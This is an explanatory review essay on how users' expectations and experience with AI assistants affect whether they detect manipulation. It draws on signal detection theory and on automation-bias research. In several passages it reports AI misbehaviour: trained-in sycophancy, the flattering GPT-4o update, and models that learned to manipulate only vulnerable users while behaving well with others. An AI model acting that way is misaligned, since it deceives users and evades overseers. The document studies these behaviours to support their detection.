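# How users' expectations of AI affect whether they notice manipulation

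## What it means to detect manipulation by an AI assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary conversation, and people now ask them about health, money, shopping and many other subjects. In these conversations, an assistant can also influence users, sometimes in ways they would object to. Whether users notice depends partly on what they expect. Most regular users have learned to put up with some odd behaviour, such as flattery, invented facts and needlessly long answers.

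For example, someone who has just installed smart lights in the bedroom asks an assistant which colour to use in the evening to fall asleep faster. The assistant recommends warm colours such as red and amber and warns against blue. It then lists products, including a bedside device at $129.99 and a night light at $19.99, and offers to help pick one to suit the user's budget. The user did not ask for products and already owns lights that can turn amber.

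Suppose two people receive this reply, which *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted from a real incident for an interview study. One has used assistants daily for years. She has seen them pad answers and make up references, and she scrolls past the products as more of the same. The other first used an assistant last week. He finds it strange to get prices in answer to a question about colour, but he cannot tell whether all assistants do this, whether the program misinterpreted his question or whether a shop paid for the list.

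The hypothesis, generalised from these two people, is that experienced users dismiss signs of manipulation as familiar quirks, while novices notice something odd but cannot say what it means. Either part could be true without the other, and very little evidence bears on both at once.

### Mental models, anomalies and quirks

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system does, how it works and how it fails. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional models, which cover how to use a system, from structural models, which also cover how it works inside. It cites research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better able to override its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls. With an AI assistant, a functional model might include knowing how to ask for a shorter answer. A structural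 model would add knowing that replies depend on how developers trained the system and on instructions that the user never sees.

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what the user expects of the assistant. Anomalies depend on the user's mental model, so the product list is an anomaly to a newcomer but may not be to a daily user. A quirk is a familiar flaw, such as an invented citation or needless length, that doesn't steer the user in any particular direction.

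When users dismiss an AI's odd behaviour as a quirk, they tend not to look into it further. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, one student realised that an AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer as correct. The student called the mistake "expected" and supposed that AI does not remember much. The student may well have been right, and nothing suggests that the tutor was steering anyone, but a user could just as easily explain away behaviour that did steer them.

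Novices have the opposite difficulty. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that users can calibrate their trust, or match it to what a system deserves, only if they know roughly what the system can do and where it fails. People without that knowledge fall back on prior attitudes and surface cues.

### Manipulation, persuasion, error and bias

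Manipulation is covert influence that steers a person towards an end they would not endorse if they saw how the influence worked. This definition does not require intent, but researchers differ on that point. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reserve the word for influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat intent as one of four dimensions, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. They argue that systems can acquire manipulative behaviour their designers never wanted, by imitating manipulative text or exploiting human feedback. The broader definition suits a question about users, because a user sees the same words whether a marketing department planned them or training happened to favour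 them.

Manipulation can be covert even when the product list is in plain view, because the user cannot see why the list is there. Checking the facts would not help much either, because deception, which plants a false belief, is only one form of manipulation. Amber light may really be better before bed, and the lamps may really cost what the reply claims.

At least four explanations fit the list of lamps.

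| Explanation | What produced the list | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | A seller paid for the placement, and the reply discloses this | The disclosure |
| Honest error | The system mistook the question for a shopping request | The list disappears once the user explains, and other mistakes show no common direction |
| Undirected bias | Web pages about sleep and lighting often recommend products, and the model reproduces the habit | Lists appear for many brands and sellers, and follow what web pages commonly recommend |
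| Manipulation | Training or hidden instructions favour purchases, and the reply conceals it | Lists lean towards one seller across many users, even where buying nothing would serve them better |

A person can recognise open persuasion from a single reply, but recognising other kinds of influence requires comparing many conversations. Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system that behaves manipulatively by chance from one whose behaviour forms a systematic pattern aimed at some outcome. They suggest that one sign of such a pattern is that the system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person. An auditor with access to the system might test for this, but someone using it to choose a bedroom colour cannot.

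Even many conversations with an AI assistant may not reveal that it manipulates people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. When only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models still learned to target them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A user outside that 2% could talk to such a model for months and see no manipulation.

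### Flattery that nobody designed

Assistants get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward function, a formula that scores any reply. Further training then pushes the assistant towards high-scoring replies while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point.

If the people who choose between replies even slightly prefer ones that agree with them, the score based on their choices can reflect that preference, and selecting high-scoring replies can amplify it. The highest-scoring of a hundred candidate replies will then tend to be more agreeable than one picked at random. This is usually called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) counts a sycophantic failure whenever the user's message implies a false belief and the reply agrees with it.

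In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, none of which OpenAI had intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

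*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome in all three collections. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. These results suggest that people do not just reward flattery. The paper also tested personalisation across 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

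Some of the most common behaviour of AI assistants, including flattery, can be either a quirk or manipulation. Experienced users who regard flattery as a quirk are right that it is familiar and that often nobody planned it. But it is still directed at winning approval, because training favoured whatever did so. It counts as manipulation when it leads people to beliefs or choices they would object to if they saw how it worked.

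### Noticing, interpreting and acting

Detection takes three steps, and a user can fail at any of them. The user has to notice that something is odd, work out what it means, and change what they do in response.

The daily user may not notice the list if she has seen so many unrequested ones that it doesn't register. The newcomer may not notice either, which the hypothesis doesn't fully account for. He will find the prices odd only if he expected something different, and he has no earlier conversations with assistants to base an expectation on. He may base it on talking to people, in which case the prices could seem odd, because a friend who knew about sleep would be unlikely to recite them. But if he bases it on web search, where advertisements surround the results, the lamps may look normal.

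According to the hypothesis, the two groups differ mainly in how they interpret what the assistant does. The closest evidence is *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), which asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, and experience its nonsensical replies. Participants with a computing background or steady previous use took the nonsense for an error. Novices thought the model was doing it of its own accord, and some saw it as an alien or a potentially hostile being. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that the problem is less the strange reply than the lack of a mental model that can account for it.

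This fits the first half of the hypothesis quite well and the second half only partly. Rapp's novices did find an explanation, and it was a dramatic one. More importantly, the replies were gibberish and did not steer anyone, so "it's an error" was the correct reading. The study therefore shows that experienced users have an innocent explanation ready, but not whether they would apply it to the lamps.

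A user may also interpret the list correctly and still do nothing. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, against 17% where it was right. Institutions can also notice a problem and not act on it. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because its other evaluations and its trial with users looked good.

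In the bedroom case, a user acts well by keeping the advice about amber light and either ignoring the lamps or asking the assistant why it listed them. Rejecting the whole answer would also be a failure. A user who distrusts everything will catch every planted link but lose a lot of good advice. Researchers therefore distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone tells manipulative behaviour from innocent behaviour, from criterion, which is how much evidence they want before calling it manipulative.

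### Four meanings of experience

Rapp and colleagues put people who had studied computing in the same group as people who had used language models a lot. Many studies merge categories like these, but they should separate at least four: frequency of use, self-rated AI literacy, tested technical knowledge, and expertise in the task.

Frequent users learn what to expect from their assistant. This could make a sales pitch stand out if the assistant never normally sells anything, or make it easy to miss if it often does. Frequent use is also not quite the same as skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to grade users' skill in about 27,000 ChatGPT transcripts. Among the most skilled users, 59% of the conversations that went wrong did so visibly, compared with 12% among the least skilled, whose failed conversations mostly appeared to end well. This is some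 evidence against the idea that skilled users become less attentive. But the grades were based on the same transcripts, and users earned higher grades partly by pushing back against the assistant, so the result cannot show that months of use made anyone more watchful. The study also did not look at manipulation.

Self-rated literacy measures something closer to confidence, and does not seem to measure knowledge. A confident user may be quicker to trust her sense that the list is out of place, or quicker to assume that she would have spotted anything serious. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three comparisons of self-ratings with test scores and found a correlation of .055, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. All three came from one research programme, which limits how far the figure generalises. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*,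 also found low correlations when they gave 288 teachers in Taiwan both kinds of measure, with some groups overrating themselves and others underrating themselves. If a study asks people how well they understand AI and then reports that "literacy" made no difference to detection, it has probably not tested whether knowledge makes a difference.

Technical knowledge, as measured by a test, could help at the interpreting step. Someone who knows how human approval shapes an assistant, or that a company can add hidden instructions, has a reason to ask who gains from a list of lamps. But they can also think of more innocent explanations for the list, and may settle on one too soon. Verí adds that knowing about AI and relying on it sensibly are separate abilities, since someone can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly, or check everything it says with little idea of how it works.

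Task expertise is knowledge of the conversation's subject, and it can reveal what technical knowledge misses. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a case in which a scientist spotted a mistake in the order of a series of tests after a model developer had overlooked it. A sleep researcher reading the bedroom reply might find nothing false in it, but she would know that the user didn't need the lamps because their own lights could do the same job. That could make her suspicious even if she had never used an assistant before.

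## Why experience could hide manipulation or reveal it

People can catch more manipulation just by becoming more suspicious, so the amount they catch doesn't show how good they are at recognising it. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity (how well someone tells manipulation from its absence) separately from criterion (how readily they call something manipulation).

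### Hits and false alarms

*Signal Detection Theory*, a New York University teaching page, explains the theory using the example of a doctor looking for tumours on CT scans. The doctor can find a tumour (a hit), overlook one (a miss), report one that isn't there (a false alarm) or correctly report that there is none (a correct rejection). For someone using an AI assistant, a hit means flagging a manipulative reply and a false alarm means flagging an innocent one.

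In this theory, every reply leaves the user with an impression of how suspicious it is. Manipulative replies seem more suspicious on average, but some innocent replies look bad and some manipulative ones look fine. Plotting the impressions for each kind of reply gives two overlapping bell curves, which are equally wide in the simplest version of the theory. The user flags any reply that seems more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A user with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before flagging a reply, while one with a negative c flags readily.

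Nobody can observe the curves or the line directly, but researchers can work them out from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They use a function, z, that turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A line at c lies d′/2 − c below the centre of the manipulative curve, so z(hits) = d′/2 − c. By the same reasoning, z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. This gives the standard formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out with methods for calculating them:

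d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here is an invented example for the two people from the lamp case.

| | Experienced user | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 80% |
| False alarms | 5% | 50% |
| z(hits) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.645 | 0 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.90 | 0.84 |
| Criterion, c | 0.70 | −0.42 |

The novice catches more manipulation than the experienced user but is much worse at telling it from innocent behaviour. If the experienced user had the novice's false-alarm rate, she would catch about 97% of the manipulative replies. If the novice cut that rate to 5%, he would catch only 21%.

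The novice's alarms are also nearly useless when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 replies in 10,000 are manipulative. The experienced user raises 555 alarms, of which 60 are right, or about 11%. The novice raises 5,030, of which 80 are right, or under 2%. After a few months he may well stop raising alarms. If his sensitivity is still 0.84, he has only moved his criterion, though an observer might conclude that he had learned something about AI. The first half of the hypothesis describes this kind of experience.

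A high criterion can still be reasonable. Suppose there is one manipulative reply for every 200 innocent ones, and a miss is no worse than a false alarm. The experienced user would make the fewest errors by setting her criterion so high that she caught only about 3% of the manipulative replies. She should set it lower if a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it might be when the assistant is advising her on her savings.

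### Adding up oddities

In this simple form, signal detection theory treats each reply separately. A user who talks to the same assistant for months can judge more accurately by combining what she has seen, and Bayes' rule describes how. She starts with odds that the assistant is steering her, then multiplies them by how many times more likely each new observation is if the assistant is steering her than if it isn't.

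Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the experienced user puts the odds at 1 to 200 that an oddity is manipulation and not a quirk. Over a month, she sees four oddities:

- The assistant lists lamps when she asks about colour.
- It recommends a fan from the same shop when she asks about room temperature.
- It tells her, without giving a reason, that her own amber lights won't work as well.
- When she asks how to return a lamp, it suggests that she keep it for another month.

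Suppose each of these is four times as likely from an assistant that is steering her as from a merely clumsy one, and that they are independent. The first raises the odds that it is steering her to 4 to 200, a probability of about 2%. The second raises the probability to 7%, the third to 24%, and the fourth to about 56%, or odds of 256 to 200.

But if she judges each oddity on its own, she starts from odds of 1 to 200 each time and ends at a probability near 2%. She considers the fan, decides it's probably nothing, and forgets it before she asks about returning the lamp. Each decision is correct given what she considered.

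Suppose another novice starts at odds of 1 to 10 but, unlike the one in the table, cannot tell manipulation from quirks. Each oddity seems to him equally likely either way, so his estimate stays at about 9% however many he sees. He starts out more suspicious than the experienced user, and he remains so if she never adds up the evidence. This fits the hypothesis quite well, since he is uneasy throughout and never learns what his unease means.

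The example suggests that expecting quirks does less harm than failing to add up oddities that point the same way. If she starts with odds of 1 to 200 instead of 1 to 10, manipulation looks twenty times less likely to her, but two or three more oddities offset that. If she never adds them up, she won't suspect manipulation however many she sees.

The calculation is wrong if the oddities are not independent. The lamps and the fan might both come from one innocent habit, such as copying the style of shopping pages, in which case the fan adds little evidence once she has seen the lamps. If each oddity after the first is only 1.5 times as likely with manipulation as without it, four of them should raise her estimate to 6%, not 56%. If all four are the same oddity repeated, her estimate should stay at 2%. Dependence can also strengthen the case. A clumsy assistant might recommend many shops, so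 recommendations that all lead to the same shop are further evidence of manipulation.

Adding up evidence also fails if people don't consider the true explanation. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes the Piltdown skull, a hoax found in an English gravel pit in 1912 that seemed to belong to an early human ancestor. Several scientists suspected that a human skull and an ape's jaw had ended up together by chance. The hoaxer then planted similar fragments at a second site. The sceptics reasoned that chance would hardly produce the same mixture twice, so they accepted the skull as genuine. They were right to rule out chance, but they hadn't considered a hoax. A user who considers only whether an AI is helpful or clumsy could miss manipulation in the same way.

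### Seven ways to respond to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer wanted to know why science students often keep their old beliefs after seeing evidence against them. They proposed that people respond to anomalous data in seven ways, only one of which changes the central belief. The seven responses might look like this for someone who believes that her assistant simply tries to answer questions.

| Response | What she might make of the lamps |
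|---|---|
| Ignore | She scrolls past without a thought |
| Reject | It was a random glitch |
| Exclude | Shopping links are the web's problem and have nothing to do with how the assistant works |
| Hold in abeyance | It's strange, but there must be some ordinary reason |
| Reinterpret | It was trying to be thorough |
| Change a peripheral belief | It answers questions honestly, except about products |
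| Change the central belief | It is trying to sell her things |

Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the taxonomy's seven responses but had to add an eighth.

Of the experiments in their 1993 review, Gorman's comes closest to the expectation of quirks. He asked people to discover a hidden rule and told them that any result contradicting their guess had a 20% chance of being an error. They often rejected the contradictory results, apparently assuming they were errors. Groups also found it harder to give up a rule that they had clearly disproved. Yet if the errors were independent, four contradictions in a row would all be errors only once in 625 times. Participants had a good reason to doubt any single result, but they seem to have used it to dismiss all the contradictory results. An experienced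 user who knows that assistants make mistakes could likewise dismiss repeated signs of manipulation as errors.

Background knowledge can make manipulation harder to notice. Chinn and Brewer describe a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which students read a study that contradicted their view on whether the death penalty deters crime. The students became less sure of their view, but after reading a critique of the study's methods, they were more convinced than at the start. Someone who knows a lot about language models can come up with such critiques on their own.

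People can also know too little to interpret evidence. The best-known evidence that a meteor killed the dinosaurs is a layer of rock rich in iridium, but someone who doesn't know that meteors contain iridium wouldn't see the connection. In a study by Schauble and colleagues that Chinn and Brewer cite, students with better-developed models of electrical circuits were more likely to change their beliefs when the evidence contradicted those beliefs. The other students seem to have lacked the distinctions needed to interpret it.

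People are also less likely to drop a disproved hypothesis when they have no alternative in mind, as Klahr and Dunbar found in another rule-discovery task. The theory therefore predicts that experienced users will dismiss manipulation as a quirk if they have no other explanation for it. They should be more willing to change their minds if they also know that a company can give an assistant hidden instructions. Novices should miss the anomaly or fail to see why it matters.

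Most of this evidence comes from students learning about the physical world, such as how electrical circuits work. Unlike a circuit, a manipulative assistant might adapt to keep its user mistaken about it, so these findings may understate how hard it is to notice manipulation.

### Frames

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the data/frame theory to describe how people make sense of confusing situations, such as a military operation that isn't going to plan. A frame is a story, script or map that a person uses to decide what to look at and how to interpret it. When something doesn't fit, the person may explain it away to keep the frame, question the frame, compare the frame with others, or replace it. If they have no suitable frame, they look for one.

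Experts and novices go through the same sensemaking steps but have different frames available to them, according to *How Experts Sensemake*, a discussion on the Commoncog forum. Phillips, a researcher at Klein's company, attributes better sensemaking about an ambush to a richer mental model of such operations, which gave people a better starting frame.

Whether experience with AI assistants helps users notice manipulation depends on which frames it has given them. A daily user who has seen many harmless oddities has a very good frame for them, and she can easily fit the lamps into it. She may never have met an assistant that steered anyone. The theory predicts that more hours of harmless use won't help her notice manipulation, but even one well-understood case of it might. A novice has to borrow a frame from her experience of talking with people or searching the web.

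If people use frames to decide what counts as information, as the theory holds, a new frame should also change how they see old conversations. An experienced user who learns that shops can pay for hidden instructions might remember the fan, while a novice who learns the same thing has fewer past conversations to reconsider.

### Knowing how persuasion works

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) starts from the observation that consumers know something about how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. People build it up over years of adverts and sales calls. Once they recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes. For example, a shop assistant's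 compliment on a coat sounds different to a customer who has realised that the assistant earns commission.

On this model, what matters is experience of being sold to. The newcomer may have used an AI assistant for only a week, but he has been shopping for decades. He could recognise the lamps as an attempt to sell him something he didn't ask for sooner than a daily user who thinks of the assistant as a tool with nothing to gain. This contradicts the second half of the hypothesis, that novices cannot interpret what they notice. But his knowledge may be no use against influence that doesn't resemble selling, such as an assistant that agrees with him a little more each day.

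Users who know about persuasion may not use that knowledge. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a chapter of online notes, reports that Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that people infer a persuasion motive only when the idea of one comes to mind easily and they have attention to spare. A tired user who wants to know which colour to choose may meet neither condition.

Recognising a tactic does not always make people more sceptical. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, found that when a persuader used a credible tactic, people who drew on their persuasion knowledge could judge both the persuader and the offer more favourably. An assistant that supported its lamp recommendation with what looked like independent reviews might therefore be especially persuasive to people who know how selling works.

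### Belief as the default

*Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a 2014 paper by communication researcher Timothy Levine, summarizes his theory of how people judge honesty. The theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't consider whether a message might be false. Levine argues that this is mostly good, because people are usually honest and communication would break down if everyone checked everything.

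Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, notes that psychology researchers often plant an assistant who pretends to be another participant in an experiment. The real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the deception is close to zero. Accuracy is slightly better than chance in experiments that ask people to judge whether someone is lying, but Levine argues that the question itself brings lying to mind.

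Levine reports that making people suspicious doesn't improve their overall accuracy, because they get better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, and the two effects cancel out. In signal detection terms, suspicion shifts the criterion but leaves sensitivity about the same. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a similar result for personality, in which more trusting people were more likely to believe what they heard but no better or worse at detecting lies.

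Mariëlle Stel and colleagues disagree. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) defend experiments in which people made distrustful were worse at recognising both lies and truths, partly because they relied on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation. Signs such as averted eyes or blinking are almost useless for judging honesty, so relying on them should leave people near chance, but Stel's distrustful participants did far worse than chance. He suspects that the experiments used an unusual set of speakers, whose manner didn't match their honesty. If Stel is right, frightening users about AI could reduce their sensitivity to manipulation as well as lower their criterion for suspecting it.

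Both sides accept that people can detect lies better with the right information. In Levine's account, people detect lies well when they can check facts, consider motives and draw on knowledge of the subject. On that account, someone who knows about sleep and lighting would be more likely to notice manipulation on those subjects than someone who has only chatted with assistants for years.

*Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies truth-default theory to AI, and one of its examples is students who used invented references. The theory predicts that novices will believe the reply about the lamps because nothing in it makes them question its honesty. Experienced users have seen false references, so they may be on guard against false statements. But the lamp reply need not contain any, and the theory explains less about manipulation that uses only true statements.

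### Observations that would separate the theories

Testing these predictions would require showing people both manipulative replies and innocent replies that are equally strange. If experienced users flag fewer of both and their d′ is no higher than that of novices, experience has only made them less suspicious. If their d′ is higher, they have learned to distinguish manipulative replies from merely strange ones, even if they catch less manipulation overall. Researchers cannot distinguish these two outcomes if they show only manipulative replies.

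Before mentioning manipulation, the researchers should also ask people what they noticed. If Levine is right, hardly anyone, including novices, will raise the question of honesty unprompted. If novices describe the lamps as strange but give no reason or a far-fetched one, that would support the second half of the hypothesis. If they say "it's trying to sell me something", that would support Friestad and Wright.

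In a further test, researchers would tell half of the participants how a company can steer an assistant with hidden instructions. Chinn and Brewer's theory and the data/frame theory predict that d′ will rise, particularly among experienced users who had previously explained an assistant's odd behavior only as a quirk. Truth-default theory predicts more hits and more false alarms, with little change in d′, unless the participants can also check what the assistant tells them. To distinguish the data/frame theory from Chinn and Brewer's, researchers could then ask participants to reread earlier conversations and see whether experienced users now find oddities they had passed over.

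Researchers could test the persuasion knowledge model by varying the tactic. If the model is correct, years of shopping should help people recognise an unwanted product list, whatever their experience with AI, but help much less with a tactic that no salesperson uses.

None of these tests would show whether people connect the oddities they notice. To test this, researchers could spread four oddities over several days, with all four favouring the same shop for some participants and each favouring a different shop for others. Users who connect the oddities should grow more suspicious when all four favour the same shop. If experienced users respond the same way in both groups and dismiss the fourth oddity as easily as the first, they are judging each one separately.

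## What studies of automated systems show about experience and missed failures

Psychologists studied how people overlook machine errors long before AI assistants existed, mostly with autopilots, alarms and diagnostic aids. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

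This research is mainly relevant to the first half of the hypothesis because it measures how many failures people with different levels of experience miss. Researchers seldom ask novices how they interpreted the failures they did notice.

### How trust replaces checking

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or following a system's advice. A person can trust a system without relying on it, as when a pilot has no time to engage it. Because people cannot fully understand a complex machine or watch it constantly, trust takes the place of supervision.

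In Lee and See's model, people who trust a machine rely on it, learn how well it performs, and adjust their trust. But people who rely on a machine tend to check it less, so they learn less about its errors. Suppose a machine makes one error in every 100 outputs, and only a check reveals it. Someone who checks every output will find an error about once in 100 outputs, while someone who checks one in 20 will find one about once in 2,000. Until then, the machine will look perfect to her, so she may well start checking even less.

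Checking a machine less often can be reasonable, since a reliable machine needs fewer checks than an unreliable one. Complacency means checking less than the machine's reliability warrants. A single missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even sensible spot checks miss some errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not overcome it, although training that exposes people to actual failures may help. Both groups also showed automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias.

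In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman had participants monitor an automated system that failed only once during a flight simulation. People were more likely to miss the failure when they had other tasks to do and when it came late in the session. By then they had more practice, but only at watching the system work. Someone who has had many harmless conversations with an AI assistant has had much the same kind of practice.

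*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that measured this kind of inattention by tracking radiologists' eyes as they looked for breast cancer. When an AI system wrongly marked cancer cases as clear, the median share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the images less often and for less time.

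This complicates the first half of the hypothesis. People can miss a machine's error because they never looked at the evidence, or because they looked at it without taking it in. In either case they didn't notice anything odd to dismiss, so a better explanation of what it might mean wouldn't help them.

### Students and pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the instruments were always right. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both the instruments and their training.

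Professional pilots did not do obviously better than students. In a related 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures they could have caught. This suggests that thousands of hours with automation offer little protection. The tasks were different, so the figure doesn't show that pilots are worse than students. The pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

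The pilots also received a false warning of an engine fire while the other indicators looked normal. They tended to shut the engine down, and some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Researchers who ask AI users why they accepted a reply should consider that an experienced user may sincerely describe a check she never made.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments can compare people with different amounts of experience more closely. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

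| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it much better than the others did, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Part of the gap between the columns exists because correct suggestions helped, so the table overstates the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI system was simulated and that the figures may not carry over to practice.

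The experiment is also a few years old, and its supposed AI gave only a grade. In some newer studies, experience has protected people more fully. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each level had only three readers, so the result depends heavily on who took part.

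*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested students and qualified staff on X-ray images. Correct AI feedback improved accuracy by 13.4 percentage points across all participants and by 13.0 points among students. Wrong feedback reduced it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. The qualified staff seem to have been better at recognizing bad advice. They probably did not just distrust the AI more, because then they should have gained less from correct advice.

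But these studies mostly compare levels of task expertise. A senior radiologist can check the AI's suggestion against the image because she knows what a tumour looks like. The hypothesis is about practice with AI, for which there is much less evidence. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, compared readers with low and high experience of AI and similar tools. Their mean errors were 0.05 and 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis appear to cancel out in these averages, which could hide a real difference in either direction. The study also found no significant effect of experience with mammography, whereas Dratsch and colleagues did find one.

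Training in AI doesn't make doctors immune either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the rest. Since everyone in the trial had the training, we can't tell from it whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

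Knowing that a system makes mistakes is also not enough to catch them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Expecting errors in general did not help them identify which suggestions were wrong, and the same may be true of experienced users who know that AI assistants make things up.

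Some doctors judged images correctly but still followed wrong advice from an AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's estimate. The opposite, a wrong grade with the right recommendation, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that recorded only the trainees' grades would have missed most of the harm from the wrong estimates.

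### When an explanation protects the machine

In the experiments so far, people missed errors or went along with them. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) examined what happens when people see the errors and have an explanation for them.

In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at photographs of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable enough to be useful. Other students also learned that the aid might err because it searched for human-like shapes, which shadows and trees sometimes have. These students trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

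This is the closest laboratory parallel to a user dismissing an AI's error as "just a quirk". A daily user who has learned that language models invent references has an explanation much like the one about shadows, so she has no need to revise her opinion of the assistant when she finds another invented reference.

An explanation of this kind can be useful because it tells people where to look. A student who knows that shadows confuse the aid can take more care with shadowy photographs, and a user who knows that references may be invented can look them up. This could make people's trust more accurate by lowering it in some places and raising it in others. But the students' trust also rose where it was unwarranted. The explanation seems to have made errors less worrying without making the students much better at judging the aid.

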